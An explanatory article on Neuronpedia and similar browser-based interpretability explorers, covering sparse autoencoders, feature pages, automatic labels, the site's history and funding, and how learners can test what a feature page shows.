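# Neuronpedia and other browser-based interpretability explorers as teaching tools

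## What is an interpretability explorer?

An interpretability explorer is a public website for browsing and testing the internal parts of a trained AI model, usually a large language model. Interpretability research studies how such models arrive at their outputs. The data for this research are long lists of numbers, and obtaining them normally takes some programming and a graphics processor (GPU) large enough to run the model. An explorer runs the model on its own machines and turns the numbers into web pages.

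The largest explorer is Neuronpedia, an open-source site that Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in 2023. The *Introduction* to its documentation describes a public database and free tools that need "no setup and no GPU".

A visitor might start by looking up a feature, one entry in a large dictionary of patterns that a second network has learned from the model's internal numbers. Feature 141630 in one dictionary for Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google DeepMind, is labeled "the concept of drift". Below the label, Neuronpedia lists the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next, including "drifted" and "driftwood".

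Visitors can also type a sentence and see which features fire, meaning they take a value above zero on that sentence. Each feature's page has a box for testing that one feature on typed text, according to *SAE Features*, an older Neuronpedia help page. The search tool on the home page runs the text through the model and returns the features that respond most strongly.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its internal numbers or by fixing a feature's value. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a beginner's explainer from Google with a built-in Neuronpedia demo, strengthens a "cats" feature and shows the altered reply.

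The visitor can also generate an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The example on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page is the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a button next to it starts a new graph. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme led work on the tool, invites people to make graphs for their own prompts.

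### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and processes that list in a series of layers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, has 80 layers, as the menus on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page show. Inside each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to a running total for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every token that could come next.

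An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a text. Activations change with the text, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, and its activation is a single number. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that the model multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream. If a neuron's activation is 3 instead of 1, it therefore pushes the residual stream three times as far in the same direction.

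Researchers who tried to read models by writing down what each neuron responds to found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata retells the most famous case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron or feature that responds to only one thing is monosemantic.

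The usual explanation for why a network would mix cats with cars rests on two hypotheses, which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling Monosemanticity* as the basis for their study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents each meaningful concept as a direction in the space of its activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting those directions overlap a little. Only two arrows on a sheet of paper can be at right angles to each other, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of arrows that are almost at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most sentences, the small overlaps do little harm.

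If models work this way, researchers need to find and study directions rather than single neurons, because each neuron contributes to many directions. But this account is still a hypothesis. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, calls superposition a "hypothesized mechanism", and Templeton and colleagues introduce their method with the words "If one believes these hypotheses". In late 2026, Cammarata argued that neurons are far easier to read than this account implies, as did Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

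### The sparse autoencoder

Most features on Neuronpedia come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, or in some papers a "latent". Many papers also use "feature" for a concept that the model supposedly represents, which can be confusing because an explorer can only display dictionary entries.

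The SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a value for every feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of weights that the SAE has learned for feature i. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

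**x̂** = **c** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d**ᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and **c** is a fixed offset. During training, the SAE's weights, constants and directions all shift so as to lower a quantity called the loss, averaged over a great many activations. In the form that Templeton and colleagues use, the loss for one activation is

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁‖**d**₁‖ + f₂‖**d**₂‖ + f₃‖**d**₃‖ + …)

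The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' values multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

A toy case small enough to work out by hand shows the trade-off. The activation has only two numbers, **x** = (4, 5), the dictionary has three directions, each of length 1, and the offset **c** is zero. Three directions in a two-dimensional space cannot all be at right angles to each other, so this is also a small example of superposition.

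| Feature | Direction **d** | Encoder weights **w** | Constant b | Sum before ReLU | Value f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −2 | 4 − 5 − 2 = −3 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 | −4 + 5 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 2.4 + 4 − 0.4 = 6 | 6 |

Only feature 3 fires. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 6 and gets (3.6, 4.8). The true activation was (4, 5), so (0.4, 0.2) is left over, and the squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. With λ set to 1, the penalty is 6, which makes the loss 6.2.

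Four units of direction 1 plus five of direction 2 give exactly (4, 5), but the penalty is 9. The exact combination with the lowest loss uses 6.25 units of direction 3 and 0.25 of direction 1, for a loss of 6.5. The slightly wrong answer with one active feature has a lower loss than both. So some of the error in an SAE is there by design, because the loss favors a short description even where a longer one would be more accurate.

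The lengths ‖**d**ᵢ‖ in the penalty prevent the SAE from lowering it just by rescaling. Without them, the SAE could double direction 3 to (1.2, 1.6) and halve the feature's value to 3. The penalty would fall from 6 to 3, but the reconstruction and the sparsity would stay the same. Enkhbayar gives a simpler form of the loss that leaves the lengths out.

Steering uses the same arithmetic. Raising feature 3 from 6 to 10 makes the decoder return (6, 8). In the procedure that Hussein and colleagues describe, this altered reconstruction replaces the original activation in the model, which then continues its computation.

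### An approximation, labelled afterwards

Real dictionaries are much larger, and they also leave more unexplained. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature page can display. A larger dictionary can also contain many features that rarely or never fire. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

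Neuronpedia's older help page calls a feature a "thing that the model knows", which is a handy description for newcomers but too strong. A feature is part of a network trained to approximate the model. Another training run, with a different dictionary size or λ, can divide the same activations into different features, so the model has no official list of them. In the 34-million dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one feature's strongest responses were nearly all to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature in the 1-million dictionary responded to popular tourist attractions in general, including the bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

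A feature's web address on Neuronpedia gives the model, the SAE, and the feature's number within that SAE, so the number alone doesn't identify a feature. An SAE normally covers a single layer. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page gives the example of GPT2-Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, for which the researcher Joseph Bloom trained 12 SAEs. The site also hosts features from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. Attribution graphs depend on transcoders.

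Feature 3 in the toy example is a direction and some weights, with no words attached, and training never required it to mean anything to a person. Its label comes later, when another language model is given texts on which the feature fired and writes a short description, known as an automatic label or auto-interp explanation. One of Neuronpedia's methods for this, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations, along with the ten tokens that the feature most promotes as the next token.

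Labelling models can give the same feature different labels. For one feature of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the label "the impact, the most, the risks". The label from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be", while the one from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 described words that often come at the start of a sentence or after punctuation. The feature's page on Neuronpedia shows all three labels and reports that the feature is active on 41% of tokens, which would make it hard to describe in one short phrase.

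### What Neuronpedia holds in late 2026

Neuronpedia's documentation lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. The home page, where Neuronpedia announced the neuron collection in November 2026, lists the same number of neurons but 9 models. It also lists 1.3 million explanations from the community, far fewer than the number of neurons. Neuronpedia's search tool covers 50 million features and other vectors.

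Unlike the features, the neurons and attention heads are parts of the model itself, so nobody had to train a second network to get them. The neurons' descriptions still come from outside the model, as feature labels do. The attention-head pages are useful without a written label because they show the head's behaviour directly on a text. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) filter the 192 heads of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B (24 layers of 8) for one that continues repeated sequences. On a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata", lines run from each piece of the name back to whatever followed that piece the last time it appeared. Researchers call a head that does this an induction head, and readers can see the pattern by hovering over the words.

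Three of the newer tools don't use a dictionary of features. The Jacobian lens lists words for concepts that the model appears to be representing at each token. When Neuronpedia added it in July 2026, the example was a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spiders" came top of the list, although the question never names the animal. Natural language autoencoders translate an activation into a passage of English. The Assistant Axis tracks how far a chat model has moved from its usual assistant persona, and can be used to keep the model in that persona.

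Visitors don't need their own GPUs because the site supplies them. Most labels and example texts are prepared in advance, but testing a new sentence, steering the model and drawing a graph all require running the model live. Lin and Chanin reported more than 20 models running live in June 2026. In *Introducing*, Lin (2026) presented the software that now runs them, which handles models up to the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lin said its speed helped the site raise its usage limits. Training the dictionaries takes far more resources. For Gemma Scope 2, its collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total.

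Neuronpedia is one of several explorers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, links to the company's atlas of neurons. Hussein and colleagues built a map of 16,384 Gemma features that readers can search and hover over.

Neuronpedia's home page lists 43 models, all of them open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the weights for others to download. Most belong to Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, with a few each from Meta, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, and one each from DeepSeek and EleutherAI. The leading closed models, such as Claude and Gemini, are absent because an outside site cannot compute a model's activations without its weights.

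The public sees only what a developer chooses to show of a closed model's internals. Templeton and colleagues let readers click through sample texts for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, but they kept the model's size secret and left the units off certain plots, and readers cannot try their own sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three Claude models, but they released trained autoencoders only for open models. Someone who learns from an explorer is therefore learning about an open model such as Gemma or Qwen. They can only infer that the chatbot on their phone works the same way, because the site gives them no way to check.

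Not all the tools work on all 43 models. A visitor can browse features of Llama 3.3 70B, but the Dallas example runs on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a version of the graph tool that includes attention, but it was available only for Qwen3-1.7B. Beginners may well start with older models. The demo page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) directs people who are new to interpretability to an earlier, easier demo built on Gemma 2.

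## Who built these sites, and for whom?

Researchers and engineers working with them built most explorers to speed up research. There are two partial exceptions. Neuronpedia spent its first months as a game for the public, and Goodfire opened a chat demo in 2024 so that users could see for themselves what the methods can do. The game and the demo are no longer running.

### Microscope and Neuroscope

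In 2020 OpenAI put online a collection of pictures showing what the neurons of several well-known image-recognition models respond to. Researchers could already make such pictures with free software, but it was tedious. The announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives the example of a researcher who claims that a neuron in the model InceptionV1 detects cars, and that the model builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector. With links to the three neurons, a colleague can look them up in seconds and dispute the claim.

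OpenAI also wanted to keep the field open to people without much computing power, since visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, anyone curious was welcome, but OpenAI saw the main value in giving researchers lasting, shared material for comparing models.

Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, built Neuroscope, a similar site for language models. The technique behind OpenAI's pictures doesn't work well for text, so each neuron has a page showing the real passages that activated it most strongly. Neuron 456 in one tiny model, for example, fires on "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs.

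Nanda also had beginners in mind, and suggested, as one project, that they browse the pages until they noticed a pattern, then type new sentences into a separate tool to see whether it held. Nanda thought this was an easy and enjoyable way into the field, but didn't expect rigorous results from it. A beginner can easily conclude that a neuron responds to cutlery when it responds only to forks. They can also think a neuron responds only to romance novels when it responds to fiction in general, if most of the fiction in the sample is romance. Nanda therefore told beginners to look for sentences that would prove their guess wrong.

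### The Neuronpedia game

According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), Lin combined Nanda's data with data and code from OpenAI in the summer of 2023 to make a reference site for the neurons of GPT2-Small. The site soon grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin called it "Geoguessr for AI", after the game in which players guess where a street photograph was taken.

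The game was meant to collect explanations of neurons for safety research and to teach the public about AI safety. Players needed no technical knowledge. They read passages on which a neuron had fired and wrote down what the passages had in common. They could also check other players' answers to earn "Bones", which they could spend on hats for their characters.

A language model scored each player's explanation by using it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of its top passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the score. But a player who read the passages more carefully could end up with fewer points. Lin gave the example of a neuron whose top passages contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation is "cat" with a color before it, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

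Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored above GPT-4's. But because of the flaw in the scoring, this doesn't show that the players understood the neurons better than GPT-4 did.

Early supporters liked the game but weren't sure what it was for. Lin had asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, on a page titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. Donor Austin Chen gave $2,500, mostly because the site was well made, and admitted to having little idea whether it would help AI safety. Another visitor to the page wanted to buy a subscription to the game but doubted that naming neurons was useful, and asked whether a model could write the explanations itself. Lin replied that the models' explanations weren't good enough yet.

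### From players to researchers

By early 2024, Bloom's SAEs for GPT2-Small alone had added about 295,000 feature pages to the site, many times the number of explanations that players had written. Lin and Bloom used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to label the features, but conceded that the labels weren't yet very good.

Lin closed the game that year and turned the site over to researchers, largely at Bloom's urging. Lin later wrote that the game had served one narrow research question and that the site could be useful to many more people in the field. In the new funding request on Manifund, Lin argued that data was growing so fast that researchers without engineers would struggle to contribute. Neuronpedia would host the data for them, much like the shared databases of genes and proteins that biologists use.

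The money had also run out, and by February 9, 2024, Lin was paying for the site personally and working more than 70 hours a week, doing everything from coding to looking for grants. Lin asked for $250,000 to cover a year. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for AI safety work, then agreed to fund the site for one year.

In March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and more than 4 terabytes of data so that anyone could run a copy. Lin offered the tools to "absolutely everyone, for free", but said the site's purpose was to accelerate research. The documentation still describes it that way: "Researchers do research. We accelerate them by doing everything else".

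Much of the site's content now comes from large laboratories. Neuronpedia hosts releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, as well as from universities and independent researchers. The attribution graph tool was its first collaboration with Anthropic. About two weeks after Anthropic announced the tool, Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had made almost 5,000 graphs. In the same post, Lin reported a record 100,000 API calls (requests sent by programs) in one day. Neither figure shows how many people were involved or how many of them were learning, and one researcher's script can make thousands of calls.

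### Anthropic's browsers and Goodfire's chat demo

Anthropic published its feature browsers alongside its papers so that readers could look through the examples behind the claims. The researcher Callum McDougall reproduced the design of these pages as free software, which Neuronpedia then used for its own feature pages. A beginner who opens a feature on Neuronpedia therefore sees a page based on a design made for readers of technical papers. In 2024, Lin and Bloom referred people who needed help with the layout to Anthropic's documentation.

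Goodfire wanted to go beyond papers and feature browsers, so in September 2024 it released a chat interface for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, with an SAE attached. Users could see which features had contributed most to a reply, turn them up or down, and see how the model's answer changed. Goodfire wrote in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that the only way to really understand a technology is to use it, and that it wanted people to learn what the techniques "can and cannot do".

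A science teacher might justify a laboratory class in much the same way, and users of the demo could see the method fail. Goodfire found that some features changed the replies reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. But users couldn't explore the whole dictionary of features, because Goodfire had filtered out a large share of those it considered harmful and offered access to them only to safety researchers who asked.

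Within two months Goodfire was promoting the same technology to software engineers. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* calls steering "zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and presents "Conscious Llama", a version of the model with several features adjusted so that it discusses consciousness at length. Readers see a screenshot of only one reply, so they can't tell how many other combinations of features Goodfire tried first or how the model did on other questions.

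### Who pays, and who picks the examples?

Neuronpedia is free and has no ads. In its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the operators said they had no plans to make money from the site and didn't guarantee that anything on it works correctly, which teachers may want to know before using it for homework.

Decode Research, a small grant-funded organization, runs Neuronpedia. The site lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Some of the people who help fund the site also supply what it shows. When Decode Research wanted to make 40 million feature pages for the Gemma Scope project, Nanda, whose colleagues at Google DeepMind had trained the SAEs, suggested that it apply for a grant. On the application page, Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Nanda said he expected to fund at least part of the work. *May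 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had also paid for some of the early SAE research whose features appeared in the game.

Nine releases on Neuronpedia's home page are tagged "Featured". Five come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and two from Google DeepMind. Anthropic developed several of the methods the site is best known for, so its prominence isn't evidence that it pays for placement. But a beginner who starts with the featured releases will mostly learn about methods from the people who developed them. A Stanford project, "Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is much further down the list and has no tag.

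The ready-made attribution graphs had a similar origin. When the tool opened, its public menus listed graphs from Anthropic's paper and from the code library that Anthropic's fellows had written. Other people could email Lin to have theirs featured. Developers naturally choose examples on which their method works well, so a learner who looks only at the menu may overestimate how good the typical graph is.

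Many pages also assume that the reader knows the field's conventions. In 2025 Lin introduced shorter automatic labels, partly because long ones took up too much space in the graphs. One feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8". Researchers understand this to mean that the feature predicts "8" as the next token, but newcomers could easily take it for an instruction or think that the feature responds to the number 8 in the text.

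The documentation sends new users to a page of key concepts, and Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, recommended "Attribution Graphs for Dummies", a two-part video course presented by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. This teaching material has grown up around tools that still follow the needs of researchers. When OpenAI's model with unusually few connections was added to the site in April 2026, Lin and colleagues warned that the work was not fully validated and told people to be careful before using it for research. Students need that warning at least as much, because they are less likely to notice when something looks wrong.

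### When a demo disappears

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its old posts that it had deprecated the demo and the API. The notice gives no reason. Lack of money seems unlikely, because Goodfire had raised $50 million in April 2025 and announced another funding round the same month as the notice. The posts are still online, including the invitation to try the technology, but readers can no longer repeat the experiments they describe.

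A teacher who had built a lesson on the demo could adapt it for Neuronpedia. Goodfire had released SAEs for two newer Llama models in January 2025, and Neuronpedia began hosting the one for Llama 3.3 70B that November, as it announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. It added steering later that month. But the demo's SAE read layer 19 of a model with 8 billion parameters, while this one reads layer 50 of a model with 70 billion. The features are different, so the teacher would have to find new examples and check that they work.

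Neuronpedia's own tools may not last either. When Lin and Bloom turned to serving researchers in 2024, they said they expected to drop some of what they built, and that a tool could become less useful once researchers had answered the question it was built for. This makes sense for a research service, but it can leave a course with broken exercises. The site also depends on very few people. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a funder regretted that Curt Tigges, the team member with the main research background, was leaving, and welcomed David Chanin's interest in joining.

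Neuronpedia's users are better protected than Goodfire's were because its code and data are open. If the site closed, someone else could put the saved pages back online, but schools without a GPU could lose the exercises that need a live model.

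## What does a feature page show, and how can a reader test it?

A feature page shows what Neuronpedia has computed about one feature. This includes one or more automatic labels, the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, a chart of how strongly it fires, and the texts on which it fired most strongly. The page also has a list of similar features and a box for typing in new text.

The table compares two feature pages on Neuronpedia. Feature 23748 comes from near the start of GPT2-Small, and feature 2282 comes from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from Google.

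| Panel | GPT2-Small, feature 23748 | Gemma-2-9B, feature 2282 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | "keywords related to academic or professional tasks or projects"; "occurrences of the word 'assignment' and its variations" | "terms and phrases related to engineering assignments and coursework"; "references to engineering assignments and tutoring services"; "content related to academic assignments, homework help, and tutoring services" |
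| Ten most promoted tokens | assignment, assignments, Assignment, ignment, homework, eering, assigned, attendant, essor, assign | ModelExpression, AspNetCore, Essay, TypedDataSet, Assignment (twice), SourceChecksum, Essays, Homework (twice) |
| Activation density | 0.010% | 0.067% |
| Text sample | 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText | 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile |

A student who saw only the labels would probably think both features were about schoolwork. The promoted tokens alone might lead the student to think the Gemma feature was about web programming, since AspNetCore is the name of a Microsoft web framework. The densities show only that both features rarely activate.

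### The top texts and the density

Neuronpedia ran GPT2-Small on about 3.1 million tokens of web text to fill the first page. The SAE computed the feature's value at every token, and the page displays the passages with the highest values. These passages are a good basis for guessing what the feature responds to. But they were all selected because they made the feature fire, so the page never shows texts on the same subject that left it at zero.

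Joseph Bloom, who trained the dictionary, warned when releasing it that the strongest examples "can be very misleading" and suggested that people new to the field look for pages where those examples had misled (*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, 2024).

Readers also have to work out which part of a text the feature responds to. One feature of Gemma-2-2B fires strongly on a passage containing the words "study population was non-consecutively included". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a page about one of the site's labelling methods, lists two labels for this feature, "con" from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and "science/tech" from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The feature should also fire on "con" in a recipe or a crime report if the first label is right, and on a physics article without any "con" in it if the second is right.

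The activation histogram shows how many tokens the feature fired on at each strength. A tall bar at the low end means that most activations are weak. The chart doesn't show whether these weak activations are milder examples of the same subject or something else. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source labelling software, reported that weak activations tend to be less closely related to the concept and harder to predict from a label.

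Activation density is easier to interpret as a count than as a percentage. The GPT2-Small feature fired on about 300 of the 3.1 million tokens, and the Gemma feature on about 2,100. Bloom found that features firing on more than one token in 100 usually made no sense to a reader, although there are harmless exceptions, such as a feature for tokens that begin with a space. In a well-trained dictionary, most features fired on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Both schoolwork features fall in that range, but a rare feature can still respond to several unrelated things.

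How often a feature fires depends partly on the text it is tested on, so a rate six or seven times higher in Gemma than in GPT2-Small doesn't show that schoolwork is that much more important to Gemma. The two models read different texts, which may not mention homework equally often. Passage length also affects the rate. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens. With passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never fired, compared with 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens. Neuronpedia's page for feature 2282 uses passages of 128 tokens, although the dictionary was trained on passages of 1,024. A feature that needs a lot of preceding text to fire could look much rarer on such a page than it is.

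### The promoted and suppressed tokens

Neuronpedia needs no example texts to compute the positive and negative logits. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The model gets these scores by multiplying the residual stream by an output matrix, which holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the same matrix gives the feature's own score for each token:

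score of token t = **d** · **u**ₜ

Here **d** is the decoder direction and **u**ₜ is the output matrix's list for token t. The page displays the ten highest scores and the ten lowest. Some researchers, such as Liu and Deng (2026) in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, put **d** through the normalization that the model applies just before the output matrix before computing the scores.

Feature 3 in the earlier toy example had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the output matrix's list is (1, 1) for "homework", (1, 0) for "essay" and (−0.5, −0.5) for "mph". The scores are then 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for "homework", 0.6 for "essay" and −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7 for "mph". "Homework" would top the positive list and "mph" would top the negative list.

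These scores are for one unit of activation, and the feature's value multiplies them. The model exponentiates logits to get probabilities, so the effect grows quickly. "Homework" leads "essay" by 0.8, so a feature value of 1 multiplies the probability of "homework" relative to "essay" by e^0.8, or about 2.2. A value of 6 multiplies it by e^4.8, or about 120. This calculation ignores the normalization and any effects of later layers, but it helps explain why weak activations may matter much less than strong ones.

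In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) studied these scores for the features at layer 8 of GPT2-Small. For a typical feature, the scores across the whole vocabulary formed a rough bell curve, and the few tokens with the highest positive scores were often related. The negative list rarely made sense. It doesn't make sense on either schoolwork page, where the GPT2-Small feature suppresses "mph", "vae" and "twitter", and the Gemma feature suppresses pieces of Russian, Vietnamese and German.

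Ten tokens are a small sample of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and they can suggest too narrow a pattern. From its top ten tokens, feature 89 seemed to Bloom and Lin to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters. When they plotted the scores of the whole vocabulary, they found that it promotes tokens in capitals generally. They saw no obvious pattern on the page for feature 4467, but the full plot showed that it promotes tokens that don't begin with a space.

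The scores also cover only the feature's direct effect on the output. Later layers use the feature's contribution too, which can change the next token in ways the list doesn't show. For example, Lin reports that for the feature labelled "say 8", the token after the feature's peak was "8" in every text the labelling model was given, yet the top logits had nothing to do with the number. *Query Lens* (2026) proposes adding these indirect effects, along with the inputs that switch the feature on. Its abstract reports that this produced coherent lists of tokens for features that had been hard to interpret.

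On the GPT2-Small page, the list is probably better evidence of what the feature responds to than of what it predicts. The feature comes from the residual stream after only two of the model's 12 layers. GPT2-Small also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into numbers at the start and to score them at the end. A feature that responds to the word "assignment" can therefore give "assignment" a high score as the next token, even though English text rarely contains the word twice in a row.

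Liu and Deng's results support this interpretation. They counted a token list as coherent if the top ten tokens were spelled alike, the model represented them similarly, and a few of them stood out clearly from the rest. In the Gemma 2 models, which also use one matrix for both input and output tokens, coherent lists were common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, almost no features in the first layers had a coherent list of output tokens, but many matched a coherent set of input tokens.

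About a quarter of the Gemma features passed this test, although the figure depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose. They then checked whether the coherent lists reflected the features' effects by setting features to zero on the text where each one fired most strongly. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, removing a feature with a coherent list changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature with an incoherent list did. A coherent list therefore gives a student good reason to think that the feature affects those tokens. An incoherent list could belong to a feature that works through later layers, so it isn't evidence that the feature does nothing.

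The mixed list for Gemma feature 2282 might mean that the feature responds to both homework and web code, or to programming homework in particular. The programming terms might also be an accident of the calculation. On a third Neuronpedia page, labeled "references to educational assignments and related coursework", all ten promoted tokens are forms of "assignment" and "homework", but "AssemblyVersion" and "BeginContext" are among the ten most suppressed. Since programming terms appear at either end of the lists for schoolwork features, an accident seems plausible. Pasting ordinary Microsoft web code into the text box would show whether feature 2282 responds to it.

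Some other lists don't give the reader a guess to test. One feature of Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia has "Contest", "Gut", "uthor" and assorted punctuation among its top ten tokens, and all ten scores are 0.07. No token stands out from the others, and the words have nothing obvious in common. The low scores alone aren't a problem, because scores from different models and dictionaries aren't on the same scale.

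### Similar features

The page ranks other features by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the toy dictionary, feature 3 has a similarity of 0.8 with feature 2 and 0.6 with feature 1. The similarity between features 1 and 2 is 0.

A high similarity means two features push the residual stream in nearly the same direction when they fire. They can still fire on different texts, because when a feature fires depends on its encoder weights. In the toy example, features 2 and 3 have similar directions but quite different encoder weights, and only feature 3 fired.

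The list of similar features helps readers find difficult test sentences. EleutherAI used features with similar directions to find texts that a good label should exclude. A reader can do the same by opening the most similar feature and copying its top texts into the first feature's text box. If those texts also make the first feature fire, its label may be too narrow, or the two features may overlap more than their labels do.

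### How a language model writes the label

*oai_token-act-pair* is Neuronpedia's name for the older labelling method, which OpenAI developed for neurons. The labelling model takes the top texts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and writes down what the tokens with high activations have in common. It isn't given the promoted tokens or any text on which the feature didn't fire.

Three models labeled the same Gemma-2B feature, whose top text cites the journal *Science of the Total Environment*. GPT-4o mini wrote that the feature was about economic agreements or negotiations, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o wrote that it was about places. A student who saw only one of these labels would have no reason to doubt it.

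The two labels for the GPT2-Small feature differ less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label covers academic and professional projects in general, while GPT-4o mini's covers only the word "assignment" and its variants. The sentence "My thesis project is due on Monday" fits only the first label, so typing it into the box would be a quick way to compare them.

The method behind the shorter labels of 2025 also uses the tokens that the feature promotes, and it lists the tokens on which the feature peaked separately from the tokens that came next. In Lin's example, the old method had described a feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The promoted tokens were all cities, so the new method labeled it "cities". This is easier to read, but it describes what the feature promotes, while the older label described the text on which it fires. A reader who tested "cities" by typing in city names could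 get no response and wrongly decide that the label was false. Lin also thought that the new method might miss subtle patterns that extend over long passages, though the team hadn't yet found a case.

One failed label on Neuronpedia shows how the labeling process works. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned pages of working notes about a feature of Gemma-3-27B-IT. The feature had peaked on tokens including "Lookout", "something", "locked", "time" and "DIAG", and the tokens it promoted came from several alphabets. The model's instructions were to find a pattern and describe it in 3 to 20 words, preferably without just listing tokens. The notes go through one theory after another without reaching a label. If the model had stopped sooner and written something like "words followed by a status", the page would have looked normal.

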